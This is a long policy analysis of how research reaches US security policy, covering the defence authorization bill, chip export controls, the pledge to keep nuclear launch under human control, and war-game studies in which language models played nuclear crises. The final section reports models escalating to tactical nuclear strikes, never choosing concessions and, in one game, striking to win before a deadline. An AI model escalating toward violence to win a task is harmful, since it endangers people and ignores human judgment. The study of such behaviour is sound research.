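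### People who carry findings into government

Fellowships place researchers in congressional offices or agencies, usually for a year. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run one since 1973, and TechCongress and the Horizon Institute for Public Service run newer programmes for technologists. Who funds such fellows has become controversial. A fellow in a senator's office can explain a finding the same afternoon a question comes up. But fellows work on whatever the office needs, which may be unrelated to their research, and they leave when the fellowship ends.

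A researcher who takes a government job has more power over decisions, and for longer, than one outside government. Nobody has to persuade officials to read the work, because the researcher is in the meeting. This route depends on elections and personal connections. It is hard to study from outside, because an official who spent three years writing about a problem may apply that knowledge every day without citing a paper.

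### The yearly defence bill

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act every year for more than half a century, as Faisal (2026) notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Few other bills are as certain to pass, so people try to attach all sorts of measures to it. Gold (2026) describes one of this year's attempts in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

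The NDAA cycle starts in winter or early spring, when outside groups send proposals to members and committee staff. The armed services committees usually write their versions between May and July. Each chamber can then amend its bill on the floor, and committee leaders negotiate a single text, generally by December. In the last complete cycle, the Senate committee approved its bill on 9 July 2025 and the final bill became law on 18 December, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. A think tank that wants a clause in the law should have draft wording ready almost a year before the bill is enacted.

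#### Autonomous weapons in the fiscal 2027 bill

Several members of Congress, mostly Democrats, introduced separate bills on military AI in the weeks before the Senate committee met in June 2026. The committee finished its work on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, its text largely follows a bill that Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on 8 June, and includes substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

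Two days is hardly enough time to read a bill and be persuaded by it. Reed is the committee's senior Democrat, and the Republican majority accepted the wording into the base text, so staff had presumably settled most of it earlier. The best time to change the bill had passed before outsiders could read it.

Much of the content was older still. Commanders and operators would have to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase already in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which has never defined it clearly. The committee tried to fill that gap by requiring that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that each weapon have a fail-safe for manual control and records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also keep a database of failures and near misses. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate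 human responsibility'*, describe Kelly's provision as a way to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The same provision urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it is far from a ban.

The committee also prohibited the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, which members of both parties had proposed in 2023. It left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed eight days earlier, on 2 June. The first proposal may have succeeded because it had been around for three years, but the targeting ban would also require the armed forces to give up more.

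Technical expertise is especially useful in drafting definitions. One stand-alone US Senate bill defines an autonomous weapon as a system that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human intervention. Another text before Congress covers systems that can "select and engage" them. Read literally, the "or" would include a weapon that only identifies targets and leaves the shooting to a person. An engineer may influence the eventual law more by pointing this out to a congressional aide early than by publishing a long article about it months later.

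In the House, a section of the Armed Services Committee's subcommittee text would update policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems. The full House passed its bill on 22 July. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), the final negotiations drew on that bill and the version the Senate committee had reported out on 16 June, rather than one the full Senate had passed.

Outside groups made another push in October, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its letter. On October 15, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the Asia provisions in the House and Senate versions. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) called for strong limits in the final text. By this stage, a proposal generally needs to be in one of the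 two versions already or have the support of both parties' leaders.

The committees released the negotiated text on 8 December 2026. The House could vote that week, although Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that some differences were unresolved. As of 9 December, the bill was not law. Shepardson and Freifeld's account of the text covers chips, Chinese cars and aircraft safety but not autonomous weapons, and it does not show how much of the Senate committee's framework the negotiators kept.

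#### How provisions disappear, and who claims credit

Negotiators can remove or weaken provisions at this last stage. The Business Times recounts that in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a lobbying effort that got the Gain AI Act, an earlier chip measure, taken out of the bill. MeriTalk reported that negotiators that year also left out a proposal to override state AI laws, even though President Trump wanted it. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that negotiators had softened this year's MATCH Act, the measure on chipmaking equipment.

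When a provision does pass, several groups may claim credit for it. The fiscal 2026 law has a whole subtitle on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). One section, which LawAI considers particularly important, requires the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) claims in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that it helped shape both the House and the Senate versions of the provision on preparing for artificial general intelligence. The claim may well be true, but it rests on the word of a group that has every reason to look effective. Anyone with ARI's original proposals could check it by comparing their wording with the two drafts, for which ARI gives the section numbers.

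### The chip export controls of October 2022

People who argue that AI research can change security policy most often cite the controls on AI chips. The research in this case came largely from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened at Georgetown University in January 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned about risks from AI. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency.

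CSET's researchers looked for places where China depended on foreign suppliers. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020), Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn pointed to chipmaking machines, which come mostly from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. They argued that if those countries restricted exports of the machines, China would have to keep buying advanced chips from abroad, and exporters could then refuse sales for dangerous uses. In *AI Chips* (2020), Khan and Alexander Mann explained that a developer limited to older chips would pay far more for the same computation.

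In June 2022 Ryan Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu published *Silicon Twist*, a study of Chinese military purchasing records. They identified 97 AI chips in the records, and American companies had designed nearly all of them.

By then several people from CSET had gone to work in government. Tarun Chhabra, a senior fellow there, became the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security in January 2021. Matheny joined the White House that March and left in 2022, before the rule came out, to run the think tank RAND. Khan also joined the National Security Council to work on technology.

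BIS issued the rule on 7 October 2022. It required a licence to sell chips to China if they exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, exceeded both limits. The rule also restricted equipment for making advanced chips, and barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories make them.

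#### How much of this was CSET's doing?

Public records show that people who had written about China's dependence on foreign chips and machines later worked in the part of the White House that handled the subject, and that the government then restricted both the chips and the machines. The papers' influence on the rule is an inference, because the internal discussions are not public. Khan could have brought his ideas to the National Security Council without anybody there reading his reports.

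There are also reasons to give CSET less credit. The Trump administration began pressing the Dutch government in 2018, before CSET existed, to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. The National Security Commission on AI, of which Matheny was a member, also recommended tighter equipment controls. The rule also departed from the research, because Khan and Flynn wanted China to keep buying advanced chips from democracies, whereas the rule cut off the best ones. It was closer to a speech three weeks earlier in which the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies.

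CSET most likely supplied people and a detailed map of the supply chain to an administration already inclined to act. That was still a good deal of influence, because a government that wants to restrict chips has to know which machines matter, who makes them and which allies it needs, and few people outside the industry could have told it.

#### What happened to the controls

Nvidia responded within weeks by offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the A100's processing power but exchanged data slowly enough to fall below the limit. In October 2023, BIS dropped the data-speed test and set new limits based on a chip's processing power and its processing power per unit of area. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own equipment controls that year.

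In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration introduced a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, which the Trump administration scrapped in May. In April Trump's officials stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China, but by August they had allowed sales again in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump said he would also allow the more powerful H200, for a 25 percent share. A year later Washington was still considering H200 sales case by case, according to Faisal.

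Congress is now trying to take some of these decisions away from the president. The three measures in the fiscal 2027 bill are the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Shepardson and Freifeld report that together they would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, make businesses track their chips to combat smuggling, and push allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment. McGuire told them the legislation would ban exports to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for 18 months. It would also require licences for remote access to AI chips.

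In *How to Secure Advanced U.S. Chips*, IAPS called for a ban on remote access to controlled chips, action against smuggling, limits on H200 licences and work with allies on equipment. All of these except the H200 limits have a counterpart in the bill. But lawmakers had been working on the measures for months, and many other groups wanted them too. On this evidence, IAPS may have helped to write the bill or may simply have agreed with it.

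### The routes compared

The speeds below are rough, and they assume that the research already exists.

| Route | Usual speed | Main audience | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy brief or briefing book | Days to weeks | Staff and desk officers | Nobody reads it, or it names no office that could act |
| Specialist outlet | Weeks to two months | Security specialists, congressional staff | It reaches people who already agree |
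| Press coverage | Hours to days | Legislators, senior officials | The scandal gets attention and the finding does not |
| Long scenario | Unpredictable | The public, occasionally a leader | Readers take the lesson they already favour |
| Testimony | Weeks | Committee members and aides | Members have already decided |
| Commissioned study | Months to two years | The office that paid for it | The office shelves it, or events overtake it |
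| Advisory commission | Two to three years | Congress and the White House | It dissolves before anyone acts |
| Fellowship | About a year | One office | The fellow works on other things, then leaves |
| Government appointment | Months to years | Colleagues and superiors | An election removes the person or the policy |
| NDAA clause | About a year, often several tries | Committee staff, then the Pentagon | Negotiators weaken or drop it |

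## How did human control of nuclear launch become state policy, and did research cause it?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people will keep control of their nuclear weapons, or have at least endorsed the principle. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, collects these statements. The earliest is from June 2022, and none are from Israel or North Korea.

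By 2022 researchers had been writing about AI and nuclear war for several years, and an American commission had recommended a promise to keep nuclear launch under human control. A man who had worked for the commission then proposed the promise inside the White House, and he has since described how colleagues reacted. Outsiders seldom see that much of an idea's progress through government. But the evidence is thinnest on whether the research influenced the commission in the first place.

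### The studies of 2018 to 2020

In May and June 2017, RAND held workshops for specialists in nuclear security and AI, along with people from government and industry. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) presented the results the following April. According to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), a main worry was that if AI helped one country find another's missiles, the threatened country might build more weapons or consider striking first. Defense One also described a scenario in which commanders order strikes on the advice of AI assistants that have received wrong information.

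Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green came closer to the eventual pledge in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, which they posted in December 2019. They argued that a government is more likely to accept risky automation if it fears losing its ability to retaliate. They also thought careful automation could prevent accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis. Scharre had earlier led the group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and Horowitz went to work at the Pentagon in 2022.

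In June 2020 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published a longer study, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), which drew on workshops in Sweden, China, Sri Lanka and New York. According to SIPRI's press release, *Recent Advances in Artificial Intelligence Contribute to Nuclear Risk*, the study proposed joint work on AI safety problems and "concrete limits to the use of AI in nuclear forces".

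Lohn and Geist (2018), in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, warned that AI could raise the risk of nuclear war without ever having "direct control over nuclear weapons". A promise to keep launch decisions with humans addresses only a small part of what they feared.

### The commission's recommendation

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through the defence act for fiscal 2019. The commission's *Final Report* lists its fifteen members. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice-chair. The other members included Jason Matheny, then the director of CSET, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Government departments lent the commission civilian and military staff.

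Researchers could formally reach the commission through public comments, which it requested in May 2020. On 30 September, three research and advocacy groups (GCRI, the Future of Life Institute and CHAI) jointly submitted *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020). The commission published a draft report in January 2021 and discussed it at a public meeting on 25 January, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. The final report followed in March.

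The chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* recommended that the United States state publicly that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons", put the statement in the Pentagon's next Nuclear Posture Review, and seek the same from Russia and China. A Nuclear Posture Review sets out what the United States thinks its nuclear weapons are for and which ones it needs.

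The commission described the rule as existing policy and cited a Pentagon handbook, which said that only the president could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The benefit of a public promise would come from its effect on other countries. The commission compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government would prefer that nobody build a risky automated command system but may build one if it suspects that a rival has. A promise could reduce that suspicion, even though nobody could verify it.

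The proposal was narrow. In a footnote, the commission said AI should help with early warning and checking one sensor's alarm against others. The same chapter opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. Anyone in the Pentagon who wanted more AI in the armed forces could accept the recommendation without giving anything up.

### From the White House to the Nuclear Posture Review

Chris McGuire was the State Department's lead specialist on US-Russian nuclear arms before he worked for the commission, and by mid-2021 he was at the White House. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 podcast, he recalls suggesting that the government say it would not use AI for nuclear decision-making. He remembers Pentagon officials replying, "Okay, that's weird. Why would anyone do that?" By his account, the sentence got into the review almost because they "had bigger fish to fry".

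On the same podcast, Pranay Vaddi, who was the National Security Council's senior director for arms control, described the episode a little differently. He said the review's drafters and the leaders who approved it wanted language on AI. But he also recalled nuclear specialists asking why they should take up AI when they already had delayed weapons programmes and a growing Chinese arsenal to deal with. The two accounts are compatible, since a few determined people can get a sentence into a review even if many others are indifferent. Vaddi added that McGuire had been more closely involved than he had.

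The Biden administration sent Congress a classified version of its Nuclear Posture Review in March 2022 but did not publish an unclassified one until 27 October, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review*. Two other public statements came out between those dates.

On 15 June the UK Ministry of Defence published its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy. The ministry promised to ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", regardless of how Britain used AI in its strategic systems, and encouraged other nuclear states to make the same promise.

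The three Western nuclear powers, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, then submitted a joint paper to the August 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, dated 29 July, they committed to human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. They described this as "consistent with long-standing policy".

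The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) repeats much of that phrase. It promises to keep a human in the loop whenever an action is "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending nuclear use. This means that a system cannot take any of those actions without a person's decision. The promise does not mention AI, and it comes at the end of a passage on accidental and unauthorised launch, after a description of the safeguards on American missiles.

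Vaddi says that Britain and France adopted their versions after the American review. That order is wrong for the public texts, but he may have been counting from the review's classified version of March 2022.

### Beijing, Congress and the United Nations

The commission had also wanted the same promise from China. Vaddi says that the United States worked on this for a couple of years, while experts from the two countries discussed it in unofficial dialogues. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan said that the two countries had never said this before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The Chinese account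 added the words "instead of AI". Vaddi would not call the statement an agreement, but he thought it was a win to get the same sentence into both governments' accounts of a meeting.

A month later Congress addressed the subject in the defence act for fiscal 2025, which became law on 23 December. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* opens with the opportunities AI offers in early warning and strategic communications. It then declares it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. Vaddi reads this as going further than the earlier statements in one respect, because if a president let a regional commander decide on particular strikes, a person would have to act at that level too.

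The UN General Assembly went further still on 1 December 2025, when it adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution demands human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that contain AI. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies on how they will ensure this. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, note that no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

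The resolution's preamble takes note of the American, Chinese, British and French promises, but several of these governments voted against the resolution. The three Western powers objected that it left out the benefits AI could have for nuclear command systems. Russia said the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first. Their objections suggest that they had accepted human control of the launch decision but did not want other countries setting standards for the rest of the system.

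The United States renewed its promise after a change of president. The Trump administration's report to the NPT review conference in May 2026 promised that a person would always take part in "informing and executing the President's decisions" on nuclear use. This wording matters more because the Pentagon does not plan a new Nuclear Posture Review, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*.

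### Testing the claim that research caused it

Process tracing is a method for testing whether one event caused another by checking for the evidence that each step between them should have left. An investigator writes out the supposed chain of events for each rival explanation, then asks how likely each piece of evidence would be if that explanation were true. In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera described four kinds of test, which differ in how much passing supports an explanation and how much failing weakens it.

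| Test | If the explanation passes | If it fails | Evidence on the nuclear pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | It becomes slightly more likely | It becomes slightly less likely | Research groups sent the commission comments |
| Hoop | It stays in the running | It is almost certainly wrong | The studies came out before the recommendation, and the recommendation before the review |
| Smoking gun | It is almost certainly right | It becomes slightly less likely | A drafting memo that takes the pledge from a named study would pass; none is public |
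| Doubly decisive | It is right and its rivals are wrong | It is wrong | A full drafting file might settle the matter; none is public |

The evidence is strongest for the commission's influence on the review. The promise appeared in the document the commission had named for it, and a man who had worked for the commission says he proposed it. The Pentagon's puzzlement is also evidence that defence officials would not have written such a sentence otherwise.

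However, McGuire's account is not conclusive, because he was speaking about five years after the event and describing his own role. On the other hand, someone exaggerating his influence would probably have claimed to have won an argument, whereas McGuire says the sentence got through because people were busy. The Pentagon officials he dealt with could help check his account.

The review's wording suggests that people outside the commission helped write it. The commission wrote about who could "authorize" nuclear use, while the review covers every critical action that informs or carries out a decision, in almost the same words as the July paper. The commission probably supplied the idea, and nuclear officials probably wrote the sentence, perhaps with their British and French colleagues.

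There is much less evidence that the studies influenced the commission. The commission says it consulted academic organisations and civil society, and Matheny, Horvitz and the staff almost certainly knew about the debate. But the commission's proposal does not resemble the studies' most distinctive ideas. RAND was worried that AI would be used to find missiles and would give bad advice. SIPRI wanted limits on AI in nuclear forces, whereas the commission wanted AI in early warning. A former arms-control official such as McGuire could have thought of the promise without reading any of the studies. The idea could also have come from *WarGames*, the 1983 film in which a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war.

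Encode, an advocacy group, also claims influence over section 1638. Its press release, *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, says that Encode "helped develop key aspects of the provision" and led a coalition of experts who worked with the armed services committees. The claim is plausible, and more specific than most because it names the committees. But by then the promise of human control had been in the Nuclear Posture Review for two years, and some of the legislators Encode thanks had proposed a stricter bill in 2023. Encode also calls the section the first US policy on AI in nuclear command and control, but the policy already existed and the section was the first law on the subject.

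#### A worked example

Some investigators quantify these judgements with Bayes' rule, a formula for how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. Nobody has measured the numbers below, which are used only to illustrate which assumptions matter.

Let the hypothesis be that research was necessary, in the sense that the review would not have contained the promise without the expert work of 2018 to 2021, including the commission's. Start with a probability of 0.3, since governments restate existing policy for many reasons. The first piece of evidence is McGuire's account. Suppose there was a 50 percent chance of finding evidence like this if research was necessary and a 10 percent chance if it was not, which makes it five times likelier under the hypothesis. Then:

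- research was necessary, and the evidence appears: 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15
- research was not necessary, and the evidence appears anyway: 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07
- new probability: 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.07) = about 0.68

Britain made a similar promise in June 2022, four months before the public American one, so the idea may have been spreading among nuclear officials without help from an American commission. Assuming a 30 percent chance of such a statement if research was necessary and a 60 percent chance if it was not, the probability that research was necessary falls to about 0.52.

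Both judgements are open to dispute. British and American nuclear officials work together closely, and the classified review had existed since March, so Britain may have been following the American text. In that case its statement is weak evidence, and the probability stays near 0.68. But if McGuire's account is only twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the probability returns to 0.3.

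The strength of the evidence that research caused the promise also depends on what counts as research. McGuire credits the commission and does not name any study as the source of the idea, so his account is much weaker evidence if only published studies count. It seems more likely than not that the commission was necessary for the promise to appear when and where it did. The public evidence does not justify saying the same of any one paper from RAND, SIPRI, or Horowitz and his co-authors.

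#### What citation counts can add

Counting citations takes less work than process tracing. Overton, a commercial database, collects documents from governments, international organisations and think tanks and records which research they cite. A citation shows that somebody involved in writing the document knew of the paper. Counts across hundreds of documents can show which institutes officials draw on and how long papers take to reach those officials. Investigators can also use the counts to decide whom to interview.

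Counting citations would find almost nothing here. The online summary of the commission's chapter cites only the Pentagon handbook in support of the nuclear recommendation. The Biden–Xi statement and section 1638 have no footnotes, and neither does the sentence in the Nuclear Posture Review. The UN resolution's footnotes cite other UN documents. But a count near zero would be misleading if years of discussion had prepared officials to see the point of a statement on human control. Carol Weiss calls this conceptual use, and it rarely leaves a citation.

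Citation counts can also overstate research's influence. SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) cites both the 2018 RAND paper and SIPRI's own 2020 report. A database that treats think-tank papers as policy documents would record two policy citations, even if no official had read either study. A ministry that uses research symbolically may also cite a dozen papers. Citation counts cannot show what would have happened without a given paper.

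### Would leaders have handed over the launch decision anyway?

Even if research led to the promise, the promise may not have changed anything. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no leader would let a machine make the most important decision of their life, and that authoritarian leaders are the least likely to do so. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces, none of which involved AI for nuclear decisions. On this view, Biden and Xi agreed easily because neither would have considered the alternative. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, in the *Texas National Security Review*, likewise finds "no serious proposal" to let a computer decide on a launch.

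The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to get a launch order to its missiles if an attack had killed the leadership. In most published descriptions, a small crew in a bunker made the final decision, so the system did not act alone, but it did take the decision away from the country's leaders. McGuire thinks Russia has an automated system because it trusts its people less than the United States trusts its own. The commission similarly conceded in a footnote that a political promise would probably not sway a government that trusts machines more than its own officers.

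The pledge was also harder to get than AI Frontiers suggests. Chinese leaders may never have wanted to automate a launch, but they rarely comment on nuclear policy, and it took the Americans about two years to get one sentence from them. If the danger is that each side suspects the other, as the commission argued, a public statement may help even when it describes what both already do.

The temptation to automate nuclear decisions may grow as AI gets better. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, said he already prefers a driverless taxi to an average human driver, and asked why intelligence and targeting would be any different in ten years. Vaddi agreed that machines might do much of that work better, but said that using a nuclear weapon is a political decision that a president must make. McGuire defends the rule by arguing that automating the decision would add a good deal of risk for very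 little benefit, because the United States expects its forces to obey a launch order and has planned for an attack on its leaders.

The objection is probably right about American behaviour so far. The commission described the rule as existing policy, and the three Western governments called theirs long-standing. The commission's work most likely changed whether governments stated the rule, and to whom. That makes the pledge a confidence-building measure, but a fairly weak one, because other states cannot check it. For example, when a member of the House of Lords asked about AI in nuclear command systems, a British defence minister confirmed that only the prime minister can authorise nuclear use and declined to give further detail, the UK Defence Journal reported.

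### What the pledge leaves out

Critics also say that the pledge addresses the wrong risk. The *Texas National Security Review* article imagines a system in which AI analyses satellite and radar data, concludes that an attack is under way and sends the leader a confident recommendation. This would satisfy the pledge because a human still makes the decision. But the human knows only what the system reports, and automation bias makes the report hard to doubt.

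The article gives the example of a false alarm in November 1979, when somebody loaded a training tape into an American warning computer. Someone had to look outside the data to see the mistake, because a realistic tape imitates all the signals of a real attack. An AI that combined those signals would almost certainly have judged the attack genuine.

The promises differ in how far they cover this kind of advice, as a comparison of their key words shows.

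| Date | Who | Key words | Does it cover warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | "human political control" | Unclear |
| July 2022 | United States, Britain, France | "informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Yes, for "critical" actions |
| October 2022 | United States | "informing and executing decisions by the President" | Yes, for "critical" actions |
| November 2024 | United States and China | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
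| December 2024 | US Congress | "positive human actions in execution" | Not clearly |
| November 2025 | China | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Unclear |
| February 2026 | India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | No |
| 2026 | Russia | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | Unclear |
| May 2026 | United States | "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes |

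Pakistan has endorsed the principle in a submission to the UN. It also joined the United States, Britain and France in supporting a text from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea. That text repeats the July 2022 wording.

Critics of AI in warning systems can cite the word "informing", which suggests that a person must take part before the advice reaches the president. But no government has said what that person has to do, so an officer who glances at a screen and forwards its contents might count.

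Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, go further, saying such commitments offer "little more than an illusion of safety". They would replace the rule with a numerical limit on risk, an approach borrowed from nuclear power regulation. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal of keeping a reactor's chance of an accident with a large release of radioactive material below one in a million per year. Saltini and Pan suggest that countries could agree to keep the chance of an accidental nuclear launch below, for example, one in ten million per year.

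An engineer would check a system against the limit by drawing an event tree, which starts with a fault and follows each safeguard that might catch it. In an invented example, an AI reports a non-existent attack once every ten years. Automatic cross-checks miss one such error in 100, human operators miss one in 100 of those that get through, and the leader orders a launch in one of every 100 cases that remain. The annual risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten million. If the operators come to trust the AI and miss one error in ten, the risk rises tenfold with the same number of humans in the loop.

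This is a useful way to see the problem, but the limit would be very hard to apply. Nobody has enough data on nuclear crises to estimate such probabilities, and multiplying them is wrong if one fault, such as a corrupted data feed, can defeat several safeguards at once. Saltini and Pan accept that confident estimates may be impossible, but they think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show how little the existing promises guarantee.

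Supporters of the pledge reply that its narrowness was deliberate. McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong", because he expects AI to improve early warning and detection. The commission hoped AI would catch false alarms by comparing sensor readings. If they are right, keeping AI out of warning systems could make an accidental war more likely. The specialists in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey were divided on this.

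The vote on resolution 80/23 showed that a promise covering warning systems would also have been much harder to obtain. Governments accepted the part of the research that required them to give up the least. In 2018, Lohn and Geist had warned about dangers that arise even when no machine controls a weapon. Four years later, the Pentagon could adopt the pledge without deciding how to deal with those dangers. In July 2026, a few months before that autumn's US-Chinese summits, the Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear powers on implementing the principle.

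## Do war games played by language models persuade defence experts?

A war game is a structured simulation of a conflict in which players make decisions, used for training or research. Nuclear strategists depend on such games because there has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. Since 2024, several research teams have let language models play instead of people. One of these experiments made headlines around the world in February 2026, many of them about AI using nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time. It also reached defence specialists, who mostly accepted that the models had escalated but disagreed about whether this was relevant to a real crisis.

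### The studies of 2024

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early experiment, reported in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Stanford HAI's policy brief on the study, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), describes the design. In each simulation, one of five models played all eight nations. Every turn, each nation chose up to three of 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear launch, and a separate model worked out the consequences. Some games began in peace, others after an invasion or a cyberattack.

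All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in a few cases they used nuclear weapons. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, a version of GPT-4 without safety training, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Developers replaced them long ago, so the results are weak evidence of how current systems behave.

That experiment had no human players, but *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a two-move game about a conflict between the United States and China. Humans and models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness also changed depending on whether the researchers had a model write out a discussion among a team's members or simply state the team's moves. The written discussions contained little real exchange, and the models could not reproduce the effect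 of players' backgrounds and preferences.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that the game had no nuclear options. The game therefore can't show whether models are more likely than experts to use nuclear weapons.

### How Payne's game works

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the experiment that made headlines. For *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), he set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other in 21 games. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself. The games involve two invented countries that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has more nuclear warheads and better technology, and the other has a much larger army and an unpredictable leader.

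A turn runs as follows:

1. Each model assesses the situation, including how far it can trust the opponent's signals and how good its own predictions have been.
2. It forecasts the opponent's next move and rates the risk of misjudging it.
3. It chooses a public signal and an action, which need not match. There are 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities.
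4. The program reveals both actions at once. The side that escalated further gains territory in proportion to the gap, and both sides' forces suffer losses.
5. Any action at a nuclear level has a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that pushes it one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knows it was one.

A side wins outright with a territorial lead of five points. Otherwise, the side that is ahead when time runs out wins.

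In one game the two countries competed for mineral deposits, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get them all. GPT-5.2 was behind Claude on the last turn and reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover". Claude predicted another conventional assault, but GPT-5.2 chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight games with a deadline. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. Some of these strongly encouraged nuclear use. One warned the player of an imminent nuclear attack and added that "success requires decisive nuclear action", so a model that launched after reading it was partly following instructions.

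No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which Payne finds "somewhat alarming". The scoring may also help explain this, because a player that concedes while its opponent does not will lose territory, and territory decides the game. The models did not see the numbers behind the options, but they could have worked this out from the results they saw each turn.

### What the "95 percent" counts

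Payne uses the 95 percent figure for two things. In one part of the paper, it is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which can be as mild as announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. At least one side signalled in every game. Later, it is the share of games with "tactical nuclear use", meaning strikes with smaller weapons on military targets. Both figures amount to 20 games out of 21. The game without tactical use was evidently one that GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond signalling in 40 turns.

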